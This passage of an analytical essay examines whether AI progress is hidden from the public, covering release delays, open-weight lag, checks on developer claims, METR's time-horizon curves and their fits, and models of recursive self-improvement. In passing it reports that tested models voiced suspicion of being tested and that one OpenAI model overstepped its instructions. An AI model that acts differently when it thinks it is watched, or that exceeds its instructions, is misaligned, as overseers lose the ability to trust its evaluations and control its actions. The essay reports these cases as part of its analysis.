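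Lovely also described an experiment in which METR gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours. With more time, the median expert did better than the agents, though at eight hours the best agents still beat over a third of the experts.

Most people don't do graduate-level science or repair large software projects, so they didn't see AI's progress on these tasks, though they did see chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". In the same weeks, major newspapers ran headlines about a slowdown, and many news sites never mentioned o3. Lovely feared that politicians would ignore progress they couldn't see for themselves.

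His evidence came mostly from benchmarks, and he accepted that the hidden gains might add up to less than the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Journalists also have trouble checking progress that the public can't see, and the magazine later removed a reference to a paper that MIT had since retracted.

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained in a widely shared post why people disagreed so strongly about AI. Many had tried a free chatbot the year before and still judged AI by its mistakes. Others paid for the best models and used them all day for programming, mathematics or research, fields in which he called recent progress "staggering". Both groups could be right. In a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that ChatGPT's voice mode fumbles very simple questions while OpenAI's best paid programming tool works for an hour and coherently restructures an entire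 code base.

Access is only part of Karpathy's explanation. He thought someone who paid $200 a month but asked only for advice or help with writing would also have noticed much less improvement. One reason is that post-training works best where answers are easy to check, which favours programming over writing. Businesses also pay more for technical work, so developers put more people on it.

But AI also progressed outside technical work in 2026. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Karpathy's explanation also implies that programmers may overestimate AI if they judge it by the field where it has improved fastest. Their impression would be no more representative than that of someone who uses only the free version.

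Axios described the same divide in July 2026. Nearly half of American adults used AI chatbots by then, most commonly to look up basic information, and only a small fraction of paying users ran programming agents. To the average person, AI felt like a smarter search bar. Yet Axios also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. They were judging whether the pace was desirable, not estimating it, but people who thought AI had stalled would be unlikely to say this. The public seems less likely than Lovely feared to conclude that nothing is happening because chatbots are unimpressive.

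### How long a delay can hide progress

As with the models that run on gaming cards, a constant delay shifts the curve that the public sees but doesn't change its pace. The pace looks different only while the delay is changing. Suppose each month of progress inside the company adds $g$ months to the delay. That month of progress then reaches the public over $1 + g$ months, so

$$\text{pace the public sees} = \frac{\text{pace inside the company}}{1 + g}$$

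If the delay grows from one month to four over a year, $g$ is 0.25. The public sees a year of progress over 15 months, so progress looks 20% slower. If the delay shrinks from four months to one, the public sees that year of progress in nine months, so progress looks a third faster. Even if each month of progress added a full month to the delay, the public would see progress at half speed, and it would appear to stop only while the developer released nothing.

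Delays as long as those in 2026 can't hide a takeoff that lasts years. With a delay of three and a half months, as with Mythos, the public would see such a takeoff start late but then progress at its actual speed. A takeoff that lasted only three months could be over before the public got the first model from it. Delayed access therefore matters most for the fastest scenarios and gives little reason to distrust public evidence about slower ones.

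Ability is not a single quantity, although the formula treats it as one. For the cybersecurity skills that developers now withhold, the public's delay in getting access has kept growing since February 2026.

### Why developers rarely hold models back for long

Competition keeps most delays short, because a company that withheld a better model for long would lose customers to competitors that released theirs. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent models, which overtake one another every few weeks. He knows of no mechanism that would let one company build a lead that the others could never match.

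In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the class of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released one, GPT-6 Astra, three months later. The two companies' prices have also moved together. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, $50 for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charged $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released eight days after Fable 5.2.

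But competition does not guarantee prompt release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors were releasing new models. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development. If the leading developers agreed to slow their releases but not their internal work, the delay before release could grow much longer than three and a half months.

Open-weight models limit what developers can hide, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI has measured how far the best of them trail the best closed models.

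| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It is one month longer than the figure Epoch AI published seven months earlier, but the comparisons cover too little time to show a trend.

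Because of these delays, when a model that anyone can download reaches some level of ability, the leading developers have almost certainly had that ability for months. If open-weight models are four months behind the closed models that Epoch AI can score, and the public waits three and a half months for a closed model, then open-weight models are roughly seven or eight months behind what the developers' staff use. The gap is probably shorter in most cases, because the three-and-a-half-month figure comes from a single model whose release was unusually cautious.

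Open-weight models are also making it harder to keep dangerous abilities restricted. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Epoch succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If the delay of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, open-weight models would match its cybersecurity skills in October or November 2026. Anyone who doubted Anthropic's claims could then test a comparable model themselves.

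### Does light use show that AI is not very useful?

Evans has a different explanation for why the public is unimpressed. OpenAI's figures show that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. He estimates that only 5% pay. OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability gap". Evans thinks this sounds like a way to avoid admitting that the company hasn't found a product that fits most people's needs. A better model may not give more ideas to someone who can't think of anything to ask this week.

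The history of the free version supports him to some extent. Free users gained access to GPT-5 in August 2025, but the share who pay was still under 6% a year later. If poor models had been the main obstacle, better ones should have turned more users into customers. (Better free models also give people less reason to pay, so the evidence is mixed.)

Average use can be quite different from a typical user's, however. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's systems processed 50 times as many tokens in October 2024 as in November 2023, while the number of ChatGPT users at most roughly tripled. Epoch AI infers that use per person may have grown up to twentyfold in less than a year. It cautions that longer answers may explain some of the growth and that Altman didn't define his measure. If the inference is even roughly right, a minority must have started using AI far more heavily while most people kept using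 it lightly.

Evans is therefore probably right about consumer products, but his evidence concerns what people find worth doing with a chatbot. Light use is a good reason to expect AI to change daily life slowly. It is a weak reason to expect AI itself to improve slowly, because a model may be able to find a flaw in an operating system even if most subscribers have no use for that skill.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

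People with less access to a model depend more on what its developer says about it. Developers have reasons to exaggerate, and saying that a model is too dangerous to release also implies that it is very good. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from going public.

Outsiders can still check some claims about a restricted model. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, which had little reason to support a false claim. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Some of the first flaws the model found are public. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers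 have fixed both.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different code. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had written exactly that text in April and did not invent the discovery later. The hash doesn't show how serious the flaw is or how much people helped to find it.

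The claims about later versions vary in quality. Help Net Security quotes a named engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the bug-finding results of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also cites a security firm, which found that one in six of the confirmed bugs the model found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Outsiders cannot ask how the firm ran the comparison because it is anonymous.

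METR, the UK AI Security Institute and another outside group tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Compared with other recent Claude models, both versions more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested. This limits what the tests can show, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. OpenAI likewise warned in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

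Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence than a score on a private test. But the manuscripts don't show how many attempts failed, how much the work cost or how much people helped.

Outsiders can't use GPT-6.1 Astra and can check almost nothing about it. OpenAI's admission that the model overstepped its instructions is fairly credible, because it was embarrassing and delayed a product. The expectation of a major improvement rests on press reports, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's internal progress was faster than its releases suggest.

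## METR's time-horizon curve: exponential or S-curve

METR tests AI models itself, so its results depend less on what developers say about them. Its chart of time horizons is the best-known evidence that AI ability is growing exponentially. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model may finish much sooner, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can keep working for two hours.

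### From test results to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

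METR timed skilled professionals with about five years of experience, whose attempts totaled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times.

Each model then attempts every task about eight times. METR assumes that the chance of success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

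$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero, so $p$ is one half. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates, such as $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$ for 80%.

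Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of almost exactly 12 hours. Figures that METR (2026) published in March imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes $\beta$ about 0.6. On this curve the model would complete about two thirds of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

The last step is to fit a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon and the model's release date $d$:

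$$\ln h = a + b\,d, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled just as quickly.

The slope of the line is more reliable than any single point on it. If METR had overstated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long, which would raise $a$ but leave $b$ unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The slope could still be biased if more skilled people attempted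 the harder tasks, because METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and remeasured many of the models (METR, 2026). The table gives horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
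| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 (4.2–18) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
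| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 719 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | at least 960 |

The value for Opus 4.6 includes a correction METR made in March. The other new-suite values predate that correction, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Changing the tasks raised the apparent growth in time horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 25-fold to 61-fold. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the earlier ones.

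The doubling time also depends on where the line starts.

| First year of data | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row for the new suite uses their old values. Horizons hardly grew between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then grew twelvefold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of that slow period.

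This choice greatly affects forecasts. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a working month (167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings, which is 11 months if horizons double every 89 days and two years if they double every 196 days. Kwa and colleagues' original extrapolation put month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but both newer estimates fall before mid-2028.

### How far to trust the longest horizons

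The March correction fixed a mistake in how METR fitted the logistic curves. The software subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$ from each curve's score, so the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and its success rate falls to 50% only near the long end of the suite. A curve that is too shallow reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the mistake tended to shorten the horizon.

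Even the corrected fit can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the logistic curve to be shallow, and without them the curve could fall more steeply.

METR tried several other reasonable ways to estimate the same horizon.

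| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Other shapes for the success curve | Up to 35% shorter |
| Only tasks whose text is private | 40% shorter, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Allowance for errors in task lengths | 25–40% shorter |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter |

The private tasks make such a difference mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical choice. Its confidence intervals already account for this uncertainty and often extend a factor of two in both directions.

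Long tasks are the scarcest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. An estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four, so the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models.

A 40% error is about three quarters of a doubling. Horizons grow so quickly that this equals only roughly two months of progress at the 2024 pace, or five months at the pace since 2019. But most of these errors lengthen the newest models' horizons in particular, so they also make the trend look steeper than it is.

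In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks. METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. In June it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not consider robust. METR also warns in its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may force it to skip some models.

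METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. These results are better evidence than the lower bound for Mythos, although the human times for many of the longest tasks are probably still estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test.

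### An S-curve through the same data

A straight line through logarithms is only one way to describe these measurements. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the pace and the date. The curve gains the most minutes per day at its turning point, which is at half the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and found a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues, using the data available in early 2026, dated it to 6 June 2025.

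The two analyses disagree partly because they measure errors differently. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues' S-curve minimises squared errors in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve is 30% too low for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors are equal. In minutes on the old suite, the errors are 1.6 for GPT-4 and 52 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so squaring them makes the newer model's error count about 1,000 times as much.

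If a curve missed all 15 models by the same percentage, the four newest would account for more than four fifths of the total squared error. The oldest models have almost no influence. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, so even a curve a hundred times too high would miss it by only about three minutes. The S-curve therefore mostly describes 2025, and a few newer measurements can change it completely.

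Ge and colleagues also report how well five curves fit the horizons.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons | 27 |
| Two S-curves multiplied together | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied together | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 |
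| Two exponentials multiplied together | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

If the errors are in minutes squared, as their size suggests, the S-curve typically misses by 5 minutes and METR's exponential by 18. But only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in the last column. The table doesn't include an exponential fitted in the same way, which would have had an error below 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves were fitted for different purposes and some have more adjustable constants than METR's. They also tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it, so a low error doesn't show that a curve predicts well.

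#### The ceiling and what came after it

The single S-curve implies that no AI model would ever have a horizon much longer than three and a half hours. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve fits closely, so it must have passed through roughly 100 minutes at its turning point in June. It levels off at twice that, or about 200 minutes.

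Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data, and its horizon on the old suite was 289 minutes. The interval for that estimate starts at 110 minutes, so this measurement alone isn't decisive. Opus 4.6 then reached 719 minutes on the new suite. GPT-5's horizon rose 55% when METR retested it on the new suite, the largest increase of any retested model. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% puts it at a little over five hours, less than half the horizon of Opus 4.6.

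Opus 4.6's time horizon is consistent with the ceiling only if we combine METR's corrections. If we count only private tasks and allow for errors in their lengths, METR's lowest estimate for the model is 5 hours 9 minutes. But two months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, about three times the raised ceiling, so the particular S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted was wrong within months.

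This doesn't show that horizons will keep growing exponentially, because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would fit the newer models too. Ge and colleagues accept that continued exponential growth is plausible, and say they meant to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one. Their result supports that more modest claim, because two reasonable fits to nearly the same data gave turning points years apart.

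#### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why growth might look exponential until it stops. They divide a model's ability into what it has without reasoning at length, which comes mostly from pre-training, and what reasoning adds:

$$h = \gamma_1 B(d)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2 R(d)\bigr]$$

$B$ and $R$ are S-curves in the release date, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants, and $R$ applies only to models trained to reason. In the fitted model, $B$ reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and $R$ reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. Reasoning became the main source of progress when the older methods slowed. Horizons level off unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

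Kurzweil explained the long exponential in computing in much the same way, but he expected the next technology to arrive on time. Ge and colleagues leave open whether it will. They suggest that AI experts have to judge whether another breakthrough is likely, since the curve doesn't show this.

They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, which multiplies together $k$ S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. Each S-curve grows at a constant percentage rate, which we can call 1, long before its turning point and at a rate of 0 long after it. Growth rates add when quantities are multiplied, so the product starts with a rate of $k$ and loses about 1 at each turning point. With three S-curves, the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.

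The percentage growth rate can only fall in this simplified version, but it rises in METR's data, where horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before. The fitted formula can match this rise because it adds reasoning partway through. Its growth can speed up when a new technology appears, so its forecast depends on when the next one arrives and how much it adds.

According to Ge and colleagues, the fitted formula and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026 and then diverge. By April 2026, both forecasts were already too low. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon every 196 days gives less than five hours for that month, or a little over seven with the 55% allowance for the new suite. Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Growth had sped up again just before gains from reasoning were due to slow under the formula.

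Ge and colleagues list two weaknesses besides their unequal comparison of errors. They assume that the two technologies multiply each other's effects, which nobody has verified. They also combine many separate improvements, such as better data and larger models, into two curves because developers publish too little information to separate them.

### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on what we put on the vertical axis. Suppose a test has ten equal-sized groups of tasks. Each task in the first group takes people 1 to 2 minutes, and the times double with each later group, up to about 17 hours. If a model passes every task up to some length and fails everything longer, its horizon is 32 minutes when it passes half the tasks, 64 minutes when it passes 60%, and 128 minutes when it passes 70%. Each gain of ten percentage points in the score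 doubles the horizon.

METR's real tasks behave similarly, though less neatly. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that accuracy on the main group of tasks is enough to predict the straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. The results do show an exponential, but it depends on METR's decision to convert scores into human working time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score, measures the same models on another scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models that didn't reason at length had improved by only 6 points a year.

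| Model | ECI | Time horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 129 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 147 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 719 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the index rose 29 points and the horizon doubled 7.7 times, or a little under 4 points per doubling. At 14 points a year, horizons should double about every 98 days, close to METR's estimate of 89 days since 2024. The index's linear growth and the horizon's exponential growth therefore imply a similar pace of progress.

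The ECI's percentage growth means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scored other models relative to them. A gain of 14 points on a score of 155 is 9%, but if Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score, the same gain would be about 1%. Time has a natural zero, so the percentage growth of a time horizon is at least well defined.

The best ECI score rose by about 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to the launch of GPT-5, and by about 14.9 points a year from then until June 2026. Epoch AI's data on public models thus show a single speed-up, when reasoning models arrived, followed by steady progress.

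Unreleased models may give a different picture. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks that the public models alone could fit an unchanged rate with one jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. How much of the speed-up comes from AI helping with research is a separate question.

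#### Are all doublings equally hard?

A logarithmic scale gives every doubling of the time horizon the same height, but some doublings may take much more progress than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They used the results to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

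This may explain part of the sudden acceleration. The horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which spans most of the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. A moderate improvement in ability in that range could have lengthened the horizon many times over.

But fast growth continued outside this range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from one hour to twelve in just under a year, doubling about every 97 days. Using the private-task estimate of about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is roughly 120 days. Both doubling times are much shorter than the 196 days of the full series, so the speed-up since 2024 is probably real, although the estimate of 89 days may overstate it.

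### Tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Ordinary work is often messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. For tasks of a given length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on both messier and less messy tasks.

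How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore do two hours of a newcomer's work but save an experienced employee only about ten minutes.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, in which AI completes far shorter tasks than METR's curve suggests. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the curve predicted. This is a serious objection to reading METR's horizons as a forecast for a whole job. However, the evidence covers only a few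 months, and employees may give AI harder problems as it improves, which would make progress look slower.

The November revision gives Naam some support, because it includes work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Post-training works best where answers are easy to check, so METR's exponential is strong evidence about work with easily checked answers and much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

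### Why twice as long isn't twice as capable

Some writers treat the length of the tasks an AI can complete as a direct measure of its ability. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) conclude from the seven-month doubling time that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year. Extrapolating to 2030, they expect AI to be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, though they note that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

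The arithmetic is right for time horizons. O'Neill and colleagues use 80% horizons, which for GPT-4 would be about one minute. Multiplying by 5,000 gives roughly 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. A system that reliably completed two-week software tasks would be very useful. This is also a much clearer forecast than "5,000 times more capable". But a person who can complete a two-week project isn't 5,000 times as capable as someone who can only do one-minute tasks.

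By the same reasoning, Opus 4.6 would already be about 200 times as capable as GPT-4, since its 50% horizon is about 200 times as long. It also scores 29 points higher on the ECI, but neither number measures how much more work it can do or how much that work is worth. The value might even grow faster than the horizon. If a type of job is only worth handing over when it takes at least a day, a model whose horizon grows from half a day to a full day becomes far more than twice as useful for it.

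A simple model shows how a small improvement can produce a much longer horizon. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $q$, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is $q^n$, so the 50% horizon in steps is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}$$

With $q$ at 99% the horizon is 69 steps, at 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.75% it is 277. The first doubling requires a gain of half a percentage point, and the second requires half that gain. Ge and colleagues cite a study that makes the same point, that shrinking gains in per-step accuracy can add up to exponential growth in task length.

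The horizon can even grow faster than exponentially while accuracy improves at a constant rate. Suppose the error rate per step starts at 1% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a month. The horizon starts at 69 steps and reaches 138 after five months and 693 after nine. After ten months the model makes no mistakes and its horizon is infinite. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, which would lengthen their horizons further, and they are unlikely ever to become perfect. But an upward bend in METR's curve could come from steady gains in reliability and would not by itself show that a takeoff had begun.

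## AI systems doing AI research: the step from steady growth to takeoff

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that AI was bound to start speeding up its own improvement, because a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but reject the claim that an explosion is certain. AI that could do all AI research might still improve more and more slowly, because discoveries get harder or another input runs short.

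Good's argument depends on feedback, which an exponential trend alone doesn't provide. As long as people do the research, AI passing the human level doesn't make them work faster. If AI does the research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as long as one round of improvements increases the capacity for the next. It doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. AI doing a growing share of the research isn't enough to show that this feedback exists.

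The debate is mostly about software, because a better model can start work on the next one almost immediately, while better chips need factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software for this reason in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, a far stronger claim. They instead ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips.

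### When feedback makes growth accelerate

The equation used earlier for transistor counts can also describe AI research if research effort gets an exponent of its own:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software, $S$ is research effort, and $c$ is a constant. As before, the larger $\beta$ is, the faster improvements become harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

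If people do the research and their effort grows at a steady rate $g_S$, the result is again ordinary exponential growth, at the rate $(\lambda/\beta)\,g_S$.

Now suppose AI supplies the effort. Software that is twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $S$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and it rises over time only if

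$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means when $\beta$ is 1.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 times |
| 1 | The same | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times | 2.2 times |

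At $r = 1.2$, the doubling times, measured in multiples of the first, are $1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + \dots$, and their sum approaches about 7.7. If the first doubling took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under four years. At $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI still does all the research.

The ratio $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on $\beta$. If $r$ is 1.2 and $\beta$ is 0.25 instead of 1, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the one before. An infinite series of doublings would then take 29 times as long as the first doubling.

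Progress can accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so $r$ was about 5 by that measure. Growth stayed steady because more transistors didn't automatically bring in more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and build on shared results quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

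### What past software progress suggests about $r$

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how many times software has doubled in efficiency with how many times research effort has doubled. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for five kinds of software.

| Field | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.5 to 3.7 |
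| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 0.2 to 3.1 |

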